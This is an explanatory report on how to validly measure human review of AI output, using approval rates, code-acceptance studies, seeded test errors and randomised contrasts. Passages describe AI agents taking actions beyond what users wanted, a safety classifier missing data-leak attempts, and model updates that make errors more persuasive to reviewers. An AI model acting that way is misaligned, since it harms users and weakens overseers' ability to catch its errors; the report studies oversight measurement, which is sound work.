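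Critics who later examined the paper's code argued that bugs in the training set-up caused much of the effect. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF misleads people, and the models are now old. The mechanism is still plausible. Two trials described earlier suggest that the form of an answer can make its errors harder to resist. Radiologists repeated more wrong diagnoses from a ranked list, and physicians gave up more correct answers when they thought a cited source supported the AI. Neither trial involved training a model for approval, but such training would reward whichever format reviewers accept most readily.

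If an update makes a model's errors more convincing without making them less frequent, the catch rate falls, so approval rises and more errors go undetected. The same changes occur when reviewers become careless, but here the cause is the model, so retraining the reviewers would address the wrong problem.

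## What approvals, edits and review times validly measure

Many things besides accuracy can move an approval rate, so anyone who reports it as a measure of quality needs evidence that it measures quality. Psychologists call this kind of evidence *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that they developed the idea for attributes nobody can check directly, such as personality. An auditor can check a ledger entry directly against the invoice, but an organisation that relies on its approval rate has usually not done that check.

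*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces construct validity to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 work and describes two core requirements. Different measures of the same attribute should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with measures of other attributes (discriminant validity). In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned these requirements into a procedure. A researcher measures several attributes, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one matrix. This shows whether two measures agree because they share an attribute or only because they share a method.

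Suppose a company has 40 review teams and knows each team's approval rate, the accuracy of its model in an independent audit, and the share of errors its reviewers catch in a test. If approval rates correlate at 0.2 with audited accuracy and at −0.6 with the catch rate, they indicate how lax the reviewers are better than they indicate how accurate the model is.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to test whether benchmarks for the same concept, such as reasoning or bias, ranked AI models similarly. Across 56 benchmarks and 53 models, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as well as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other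 bias benchmarks.

Review metrics can have the same problem. Approvals, edits and comments all come from the same reviewer using the same screen. They can rise and fall together even when the model hasn't changed, so an improvement in all three may be only one piece of evidence.

### Three tests for an approval rate

The first test of an approval rate is whether it agrees with a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as an audit. This agreement is called convergent validity, and researchers often test nothing else. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined 50 tasks in which researchers used language models as measuring instruments. The researchers checked convergent validity in 38 tasks and did no validation in eight. In 28 of the other 42, they checked only one aspect of validity.

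The second test is whether the rate stays the same when only the reviewer's circumstances change. If the same model doing the same kind of work has a higher approval rate on Friday afternoon than on Tuesday morning, the rate partly reflects when the review happened. An approval rate can pass the first test and fail this one. For example, it might rank three models correctly when the same people review all three in the same month, but be useless for comparing March with September.

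The third test is whether the rate changes when somebody adds known errors. Replacing 50 correct items in 1,000 with wrong ones should, by the override equation, raise the override rate by 5% of the gap between the catch rate and the false-rejection rate. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct items, the override rate should rise by 3.75 percentage points. If they catch 40% with the same false-rejection rate, it should rise by 1.75 points, and if they approve everything, it should not change.

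All three tests depend on what "quality" means. Desai and colleagues caution that two benchmarks may agree only weakly because their designers had different, equally reasonable ideas of what they were measuring. Similarly, a developer can find a suggestion useful even if it is incorrect, or not want correct code in a particular project.

### Code suggestions: accepted, edited and kept

Early data from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, allow versions of the first two tests. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched four weeks of usage records to survey answers from 2,047 users. Developers accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. On average, 64% of a user's accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds. After ten minutes, 46% were unchanged and 76% were at least mostly intact.

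Acceptance correlated with how productive users said they felt (0.24) more strongly than any other measure in the study did. The share of accepted suggestions that lasted ten minutes barely correlated with how productive users felt (0.04 or less). Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough draft worth tinkering with may help more than a perfect but obvious line. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the model made a mistake.

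This is some evidence that acceptance measures perceived usefulness, but acceptance accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. Both measures also come from the same person, who accepted the suggestions and answered the survey. Neither involves checking whether the code was right.

On the second test, with the same model throughout, acceptance among US users was 21.2% during working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. If a company released an identical model on a Friday night and compared weekend acceptance with acceptance during working hours, it would see a rise of about two percentage points.

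The hour made almost no difference to acceptance once the study's regression accounted for each user's habits. People who worked mostly on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions overall, and everyone accepted fewer at times when they didn't usually code. So the differences between hours came largely from who was working, and perhaps from what they were working on, since personal projects may be easier for Copilot. Acceptance is therefore not a valid measure of the model, but these data don't show that tired or relaxed reviewers checked suggestions less carefully at night.

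A change in presentation could change the rate much more. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool could split each suggestion in two and show the second half only after the developer accepts the first. If developers would accept 27 of 100 whole suggestions, and both halves of those same 27 when split, the tool would show 127 pieces and get 54 acceptances. The rate would rise from 27% to 43%, although the developers would end up with the same code.

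Some teams use a stricter definition of acceptance. For Ansible Lightspeed, a code assistant for IT automation, *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions. The rate falls to 49.1% when it includes only accepted suggestions that users changed by less than half. Users deleted or largely rewrote about a quarter of the suggestions they initially accepted. The stricter rate is a better measure of how much of the model's text people use, but it still depends on users noticing errors in that text.

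Rejection is just as ambiguous. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 open-source projects where both AI agents and people suggested changes during code review. Developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones. Over half of the agents' unadopted suggestions were either wrong or addressed problems that developers had fixed another way. In the second case, the agent may have found a real fault, but its suggestion still lowers the adoption rate.

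### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Automated tests provide an independent standard for code, but maintainers, the people responsible for a project, want more than code that works. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared the two standards in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

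METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's pull requests, four of which had passed the tests. They considered none of the 15 ready to merge. Three of the four that passed did the main job correctly, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four. The sample is tiny, and METR's staff were guessing at what the maintainers would accept.

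A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that these projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

Maintainers approved 68% of these changes, all of which the projects had found good enough, so a team that read the 32% override rate as an error rate would be badly wrong. Some of the objections may reflect the set-up, since the maintainers were judging old problems without their usual automated checks. Standards may also have changed, or two careful people may simply disagree about style.

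METR therefore reports each model's result as a share of the human result, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. On this scale, maintainers' acceptance was about 24 points below the pass rate on automated tests. The adjustment is sensible but imprecise, because it relies on only 47 human changes. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would give the same model a score between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars exclude this uncertainty.

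The baseline alone cannot explain the gap. Even if reviewers had accepted only 55% of human changes, adjusted acceptance would have stayed below the test results, because the unadjusted gap was 35 points. METR also found that acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but regards this as weak evidence. The newest model it examined was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better on code quality.

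Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. Agreement with tests is therefore a fair check on whether an approval rate tracks working code, but a poor one for code that a project should accept.

### How long merged code lasts

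Another possible standard is how long code lasts after the merge, since bad agent-written code should soon need changing. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects, and compared agent and human code within the same project. At any given moment, agent lines were 17% less likely than human lines to be modified when each pull request counted equally. The difference was not statistically significant when each line counted equally, which let a few huge pull requests dominate.

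Rahman and colleagues use an invented project to show how much the choice between counting lines and counting pull requests can matter. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody changes. The share of code modified is 91% by lines but 1% by pull requests.

Their follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), ran 88 versions of the analysis with different but defensible choices. In nearly all of them, code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted about as long as human code or longer. Code from the autonomous agent Devin was modified sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, but only if each line counted as independent evidence. One commit often changes hundreds of lines, and when the analysis accounted for this, only three of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference.

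Even if measured perfectly, how long code survives unmodified would be a doubtful measure of its quality, and so weak evidence that a reviewer was right to approve it. A file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether someone would modify the agent code in it than the code itself was. Flawless code may be changed within a month if people often edit its file, and a bug can last for years in a file they rarely edit. Only 35.6% of modifications to agent code were bug fixes, close to the 32.5% for human code.

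### The bookkeepers whose corrections did not last

*Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) tries to measure reviewers from their logs, using six months of records from an AI accounting platform. The records cover 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers for 1,184 client businesses. For each transaction, the model proposed details such as the vendor and the ledger account. The bookkeepers confirmed 71% of proposals unchanged and corrected 29%.

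Sinha and Pandey wanted to know which reviewers added value. They treated each bookkeeper's work for one client as a unit and kept the 3,579 such pairs with at least 20 reviews. They then scored each pair from 0 to 100 on behaviour alone:

score = 100 × (0.4 × time + 0.3 × (1 − self-correction) + 0.3 × consistency)

The time component is highest when reviews average 30 seconds to five minutes, and reviews under ten seconds get half marks. Self-correction is the share of their own decisions that reviewers later undid. Consistency measures the average length of runs of identical verdicts, with full marks for five or more.

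To check the score, they used *correction survival*, the share of a reviewer's corrections that no other reviewer later overturned. Among reviewers who rarely revised their own decisions, they called those with survival of at least 85% experts and the rest overconfident. The 1,211 expert pairs averaged 99.2% survival, with a behaviour score of 70.1. The 577 overconfident pairs averaged 5.2% survival, with a higher behaviour score of 76.2.

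Sinha and Pandey conclude that speed, few revisions and consistency can't distinguish an expert from someone who is confidently wrong. The formula alone makes this plausible, since a reviewer who confirms every entry within ten seconds and never returns to one scores 80, above the average of either group. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) makes the same point about language models used to label texts. Five runs of one model agreed almost perfectly, which showed that the model was consistent but not that its labels were right.

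The gap between 99.2% and 5.2% is much less informative than it looks, because Sinha and Pandey grouped reviewers by how often their corrections survived and then compared the groups on that same measure. If every reviewer were equally good, with a 90% chance that any correction would last, and each made one correction, this sorting would still produce one group at 100% and another at 0%. Very small numbers of corrections per reviewer would therefore produce a gap just as sharp by chance, although Sinha and Pandey argue that the gap is too sharp to be noise.

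There is reason to suspect that the overconfident pairs made few corrections. The paper also reports that 98.4% of corrections survived overall. If that figure covers all corrections, the overconfident pairs made at most about 1.7% of them, though they were 16% of all pairs. That is an average of fewer than five corrections per pair in six months. Some pairs may have made none, and the paper doesn't explain how it scored such cases. Many of the "overconfident" reviewers may have approved nearly everything, either because they weren't checking or because their clients' books were easy.

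Another comparison in the study avoids the circular sorting because it groups pairs by behaviour score and measures survival separately. Average survival was 68.8% for pairs with high scores and 98.7% for pairs with low scores. This is better evidence that the score fails as a measure of expertise, but the comparison would still be distorted if reviewers with few or no corrections pulled down the average for the high scorers.

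A wrong correction also survives unless another reviewer reopens the entry, notices the mistake and changes it. Suppose 20% of corrections are wrong, colleagues reopen one in ten, and they fix 80% of the wrong ones they see. Then 1.6% of corrections are overturned and 98.4% survive. The survival rate would be the same if only 2% of corrections were wrong and colleagues reopened every correction. On this platform, a bookkeeper typically looks after the same clients for months, so second looks may be rare. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that a wrong correction can survive among overconfident colleagues.

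The same doubt applies to their finding that experience makes no difference. Survival stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from a reviewer's first week to beyond the sixteenth, which they take as a sign that good judgement is a stable trait. But a survival rate that starts at 98.6% has almost no room to rise, and bookkeepers could get much better at spotting the model's errors without changing it.

Sinha and Pandey also trained a second model to predict which proposals reviewers would correct. Among the 20% of transactions it rated most doubtful, reviewers had corrected 92.5%. Such a model could save a great deal of work. The paper calls these corrections "genuine errors", but they are only reviewers' verdicts. If bookkeepers habitually approve a certain kind of mistake, the second model will learn to rate such entries as not needing review.

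### Selective labels

Correction survival can be measured only for proposals that reviewers corrected. The 71% that bookkeepers confirmed have no survival score, so a reviewer who let hundreds of errors through could still have a perfect survival score. This is an example of *selective labels*, where a person's decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Similarly, a bank has to lend to people to learn whether they default, and a software team has to merge code to learn whether it fails in use.

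Later failures are still worth counting because they can help explain a change in the override rate. In the earlier example, the rate fell from 20% to 12%, either because the model improved or because reviewers caught half as many errors. If every missed error is eventually found, the failure rate among approved items falls from 5% to 2.1% in the first case and rises to 13.6% in the second.

Errors may take a long time to surface. With the lower catch rate, 120 errors escape per 1,000 items. If only one in six has surfaced when the team counts failures, it finds 20, about as many as the better model would eventually produce.

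Failures among approved items also can't determine the model's error rate, because nobody knows how many of the overridden items were wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, the team finds 63 failures among those approved, and reviewers overrode another 120. The error rate is 6.3% if every override was needless and 18.3% if every one was justified. This range is useful, but it's too wide to show whether a model whose error rate was previously 15% has improved.

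Comparing two models by the failure rate of their approved items can rank the worse model higher if its reviewers catch a larger share of its errors. Suppose the first model is wrong 20% of the time and strict reviewers catch 90% of its errors, while the second is wrong 10% of the time and lax reviewers catch half. If neither group rejects correct work, 2.4% of the first model's approved items are wrong, compared with 5.3% of the second's.

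Research on how long agent code lasts covers only merged code, which may affect its results. In the 256 projects that met Rahman and colleagues' selection criteria, maintainers had merged about half of the agents' pull requests and three quarters of the human ones. If they rejected the weaker agent code, the agent code they merged could last as long as human code even if the agents' work was worse overall. Data on appeals against insurers' denials have the opposite gap, because they cover only rejected requests.

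The remedy is to obtain outcomes for some of the cases that would otherwise have none. In METR's study, maintainers mostly reviewed code that had passed the automated tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. To check that assumption, METR also had them review 31 failing changes, covering 27 problems. Only one of the 27 problems had valid code that the tests had rejected, but with so few cases, the true share could still be close to a fifth. A bookkeeping firm could likewise have an auditor examine a random sample of both confirmed and corrected entries without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

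## Testing reviewers with items of known quality

An auditor who rechecks a bookkeeper's entries learns afterwards which ones were wrong. The bookkeeper's firm can also test her with *seeded items*, which are items of known quality placed in a reviewer's queue. If the firm plants 50 wrong entries over three months and she corrects 30 of them, her catch rate on those entries is 60%. This rate doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, because the firm made the errors itself.

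The share of seeded errors that a reviewer approves measures how often she misses errors, but not how often the model makes them. The share of seeded correct entries that she rejects measures her false-rejection rate. With both rates, the firm can use the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate the model's error rate from her override rate, as long as the override rate excludes the seeded entries.

Repeating the test helps explain why the override rate has changed. If the rate falls from 20% to 12% while reviewers still catch 80% of comparable seeded errors, they probably haven't stopped checking. A better model or easier cases is a more likely explanation.

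### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners like this for more than 20 years. Software called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who commented in 1964 on similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

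In the United States, managers check the results every month and send screeners who score below a target for retraining, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the congressional watchdog GAO. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may replace images that nearly everyone spots and re-examine those that people often miss. But in fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. The TSA blamed new X-ray machines that couldn't yet run the software and old ones that couldn't upload results automatically.

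The best evidence on whether these tests work comes from one European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who spotted more projected threats also caught more real items. A hit rate one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise an average screener's chance of passing from 79% to about 85%.

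However, screeners detected a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones. The projected images are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but detection rates based on them overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

The average hit rate on projected images also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have started to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. The results of a seeded test can become ambiguous in the same way as an approval rate if reviewers get to know the seeded items.

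### Making the seeds realistic

An error planted to test reviewers must never take effect. In a draft for financial firms, Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally inserting harmless but materially wrong agent actions and intercepting them before they change anything. Bookkeeping software, for example, would show the reviewer a planted entry like any other, record the verdict, and delete the entry even if the reviewer approved it.

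The seeds also need to be about as hard to spot as the model's own mistakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images from their own airport, each with a threat projected into it. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a weapon seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no attacker would put it. They judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag. Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, which would inflate the catch rate.

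Ghanem proposes checking whether seeded errors are good substitutes for the model's own by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by the miss rate on errors seeded from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means that they are. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of seeded errors but 40% of the model's own, a ratio of 2. In the earlier example with an override rate of 12%, a catch rate of 80% gave an error rate of 9.3%. Using the 60% catch rate for the model's own errors instead gives an error rate of 12.7%. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the model changes.

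A team could avoid much of this problem by using the model's real past errors as seeds. But the override log contains only errors that reviewers have already caught, which are likely to be easier to spot. Errors found by auditing randomly chosen items, including approved ones, make fairer seeds.

Automated reviewers can also score better on invented errors than on real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The real sample is small, however, and also covers dangers other than data leaks.

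### Hiding the test and including correct items

Reviewers can know that tests happen, as airport screeners do, as long as they can't tell which items are planted. A bookkeeper who notices that planted invoices always arrive on the first of the month can catch every one without checking any others. Planted items should therefore arrive at unpredictable times, through the usual channel and with ordinary-looking details.

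Immediate feedback can motivate and train reviewers, but it also changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected nothing. A team that mainly wants to measure reviewers' behaviour can withhold the results until the test period ends.

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) makes this point about industrial inspection, where calling every product faulty gives both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. The seeds should therefore include correct items, and Ghanem suggests matching these to the faulty ones. If all the faulty seeds are large invoices from new suppliers, some of the correct seeds should be too, or reviewers may learn to reject that type of invoice.

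Correct seeds take more work to prepare than wrong ones. Anyone can change a digit in an invoice total, but somebody has to check an entry thoroughly to confirm that it is correct. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the system gave only the total number of bags that screeners had rejected when no threat image was projected. Many of these bags contained oversized liquids or electronics that the passenger should have taken out, so the total included rejections that were not false alarms.

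### How many seeds a team needs

Airports typically project images of threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. At a rate of 2%, a bookkeeper who reviews 50 entries a day would get one seed a day, so collecting 100 seeds would take about five months.

For a measured catch rate s based on n seeded errors, the 95% interval is approximately

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 72% to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% between two periods, a team needs about 80 seeded errors in each period. For a fall from 80% to 70%, it needs about 290 in each. A team that only wants its overall catch rate can combine results from several reviewers, but the interval will be too narrow if reviewers differ widely and a few of them see most of the seeded errors.

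Ranking individuals is harder. Psychologists use *reliability* for the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. Multiplying the number of seeds by k changes a reliability of r to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula, the Spearman-Brown prediction, fitted the airport data well. On average, it took 125 projected images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. In the last six months they studied, reaching 0.7 took 189 images because most screeners scored near the top and their scores differed little. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommends aggregating results and allowing for how difficult each image is.

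### Anthropic's test with dangerous commands

Anthropic suspected that many Claude Code users approve commands by reflex, because users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. It published a seeded test of this in August 2026.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

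Only 143 testers caught the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% interval roughly 11.5% to 15.7%), so chance in who took part can't explain such a low rate. This is an average over whole sessions, in which the rate fell, as mentioned earlier, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). It stopped 800 that the tester had approved and let through six that the tester had caught. Auto mode and the tester both missed 110. Auto mode's catch rate did not fall in longer sessions, which suggests that later commands were no harder to recognise than earlier ones, at least for the classifier.

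The result is strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among routine ones, but weaker evidence of how often real users do so. Having no project of their own at stake may have made the testers careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than a developer at home.

Each tester was shown only one dangerous command, so the study can't show how the catch rate varies from person to person. Every tester might have a 13.6% chance of noticing one, or about one in seven might notice nearly every time and the rest almost never. Choosing better reviewers would help much more in the second case.

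The 17% and 5% catch rates also come from different people. Suppose careful testers always catch 25% of dangerous commands, hasty ones always catch 5%, and only hasty testers get through 50 prompts before their session ends. If 60% of the testers who see the command early are careful, the early catch rate is 17% and the late one is 5%, even though nobody's attention has declined. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group. If only 100 saw the command late, a 5% catch rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. To show that individuals become less careful, a study would have to give each person several dangerous commands at random points and compare their early and late results.

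Anthropic had a product change to justify, and dangerous commands were a favourable test for its classifier, which is designed to block irreversible and destructive actions. The study also reports no false-rejection rate for the testers, although Anthropic had earlier found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The comparison of 89% with 13.6% therefore covers only how often each reviewer stopped dangerous commands. The low figure for people doesn't depend on the classifier, though, and the obvious danger should have made their task easier.

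Some evidence from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison left out unflagged sessions.

### From the catch rate to the share of dangerous prompts

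It is tempting to combine the two main figures. Users reject 3% of real prompts (R) and testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands (s), so the share of real prompts that are dangerous (e) would be

e = (3% − f) / (13.6% − f)

where f is the share of safe prompts that users reject. Nobody has published f, and the answer depends almost entirely on it.

| Safe prompts rejected (f) | Implied share of dangerous prompts (e) | Dangerous prompts caught, per 1,000 prompts | Dangerous prompts approved, per 1,000 prompts |
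|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 30 | 191 |
| 1% | 16% | 22 | 137 |
| 2% | 8.6% | 12 | 74 |
| 2.9% | 0.9% | 1 | 8 |
| 3% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The same rejection rate could occur with no dangerous prompts or with more than one in five. The top of the range isn't credible, and Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. Its earlier article reported a 93% approval rate. With the same catch rate, that would mean as many as just over half of all prompts could be dangerous.

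The true value of f is probably very close to 3%. People reject safe commands for many reasons, such as wanting a different approach or having changed their mind. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one rejection in 220 stops a dangerous command, so the rejection rate contains almost no information about danger.

Measuring f precisely enough to fix this would take a very large number of test prompts. Near the bottom of the table, an error of 0.1 points in f moves the estimated share of dangerous prompts by almost a full point, and estimating f to within 0.1 points would take about 110,000 prompts known to be safe. When serious errors are this rare, a team learns more by examining many actions directly, or by looking only for serious errors.

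The catch rate may also differ between testers and real users. If f is 2%, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% implies that 8.6% of prompts are dangerous. If real users working on their own code catch 50% of dangerous commands, only 2.1% of prompts are dangerous, and if they catch 5%, as testers did late in their sessions, 33% are. An analyst also can't use a catch rate for obviously dangerous commands to estimate how often reviewers catch subtler mistakes, such as a command that edits the wrong file. The reviewers, working conditions and type of error all need to match those in the log before an analyst puts a seeded catch rate into the equation.

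### Whether seeding makes reviewers more vigilant

People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, and seeding makes them more common. Critics can therefore object that reviewers are more vigilant during a seeded test than in their normal work.

This effect is larger when errors are rarer to begin with. If 5% of the model's items are wrong and 2% of the queue is seeded errors, the share of wrong items in the queue rises to 6.9%. For the ideal observer described earlier, with a d′ of 2, that would raise the catch rate from 32% to 38%. But if only one of the model's items in 1,000 is wrong and 1% of the queue is seeded errors, wrong items become about eleven times as common, and the measured catch rate could be far too high.

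Airports consider the extra vigilance a benefit and project threats partly to produce it. If a team keeps seeding permanently at the same rate, the measured catch rate reflects how reviewers now work, so the objection mostly no longer applies. It applies again if the team stops seeding but keeps using the old figure. If a team changes the insertion rate between two periods, it also can't tell whether a change in the catch rate came from the reviewers or from the test.

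Anthropic's design instead avoids the problem by showing each tester only one dangerous command, so earlier ones can't have made the tester more alert. But a team needs hundreds of reviewers to get a precise figure this way, and few teams have that many.

A team with several groups of reviewers can directly measure how seeding affects the catch rate by randomly assigning the groups different insertion rates. If groups whose items include 1%, 2% and 4% seeded errors catch 62%, 64% and 68% of them, a straight line through the results gives an estimated catch rate of about 60% without seeding. That estimate holds only if the trend continues down to zero, and the catch rate may fall faster when errors are very rare.

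## Logged contrasts that separate the model from the reviewer

Seeded items test reviewers with errors the team made. A team can also learn from the model's real output by using a *logged contrast*, a recorded comparison in which only one thing differs, such as the model version or whether reviewers see the model's output. Random assignment is the most reliable way to keep everything else the same, because it spreads easy cases and strict reviewers across both sides.

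| Design | What the team randomises | What it logs | What it estimates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new version on the same kind of task | Which version handles each task | Version and verdict | The version's effect on approval, with current reviewers | Whether the approved items are right |
| Output shown or hidden | Whether the reviewer sees the output | The output in both cases, and the decision | How seeing the output changes decisions | What the model would do alone; skill that reviewers have lost since it arrived |
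| Silent trial | Nothing | Output that no reviewer sees, and the reviewers' decisions | Agreement without influence; the error rate, if someone grades the output | How reviewers respond to the output |
| First judgement before the output | Nothing, or which items require one | First judgement, output and final verdict | How often the output changes a reviewer's mind | How reviewers behave when they don't have to commit first |
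| Blind second review | Which items a second person reviews | Both verdicts | How much the verdict depends on the reviewer | Errors that both people overlook |

### Two versions in the same season

Suppose reviewers approved 80% of a model's items in spring and 88% of a new version's items in autumn. The team kept the old version running in autumn, sent each task to one of the two versions at random, and didn't tell reviewers which version had produced each item. Reviewers approved 86% of the old version's autumn items.

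| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 86% |
| New version | no data | 88% |

The old version didn't change, so six points of the eight-point rise come from drift in review. The other two points are the difference between the versions when the same reviewers judged both in the same weeks.

Attributing the six points to review assumes that the tasks were no easier in autumn. To check, the team could add stored spring items to the autumn queue, for reviewers who haven't seen them. If the reviewers approve 86% of these items, something about the reviewing has changed, but if they approve 80%, the autumn tasks were probably easier.

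With 1,000 items per figure, the 95% interval is about 3 to 9 points for the drift and about −1 to 5 points for the difference between versions. The team would need about 4,400 items from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points.

The empty cell matters if the team wants to know how much the model has improved. The team can't send the new version's output back to the spring reviewers, who may have been better at telling it from the old version's. Suppose the old version's error rate is 20% and the false-rejection rate is 5% throughout. By the override equation, the catch rate fell from 80% in spring to 50% in autumn. If the catch rate in each season is the same for both versions, the new version's error rate is 15.6%, and the spring reviewers would have approved 83.3% of its items. The new version would then have raised approval by 3.3 points in spring,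 and reviewer drift would account for the remaining 4.7 points of the overall rise.

In this example, the error rate fell by 4.4 points but the autumn approval rates differed by only two points, because reviewers who missed half the errors also missed much of the difference between versions.

The two points might also reflect more persuasive output. Suppose the new version makes as many errors as the old one, 20%, but they are harder to spot, so reviewers catch 40% of them instead of 50%. Reviewers would again approve 88% of its items. Out of 1,000 items, they would miss 120 errors, compared with 100 for the old version. If the new version's error rate is instead 15.6%, they would miss only 78.

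Random assignment can't distinguish these cases, because persuasiveness is a property of the version. The team needs independent graders to check a random sample of both versions' items against the invoice or a set of tests, without knowing the version or the first reviewer's verdict. They would have to grade about 1,150 items per version to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 15.6% from one of 20%. Fewer items would usually be enough if both versions attempted the same tasks.

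### Risk scores in bail hearings

Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised which cases came with an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation for the judge at a first court appearance. At this hearing, the judge either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into the recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

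*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The researchers had the algorithm's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it. Judges made the recommended decision 75.5% of the time when they saw the recommendation and 69.9% of the time when they didn't. Seeing it therefore increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. An ordinary approval log would contain only the 75.5% figure, although most of that agreement would have occurred even if the judges hadn't seen the recommendation.

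Judges set cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, so an analyst who looked only at the bail rate would have concluded that the recommendations changed nothing.

To find out whether judges decided better, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with selective labels. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, so the total number of wrong decisions is unknown. With random assignment, however, the difference between the two groups can still be calculated:

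change in wrong decisions = change in harmful releases − change in harmless releases

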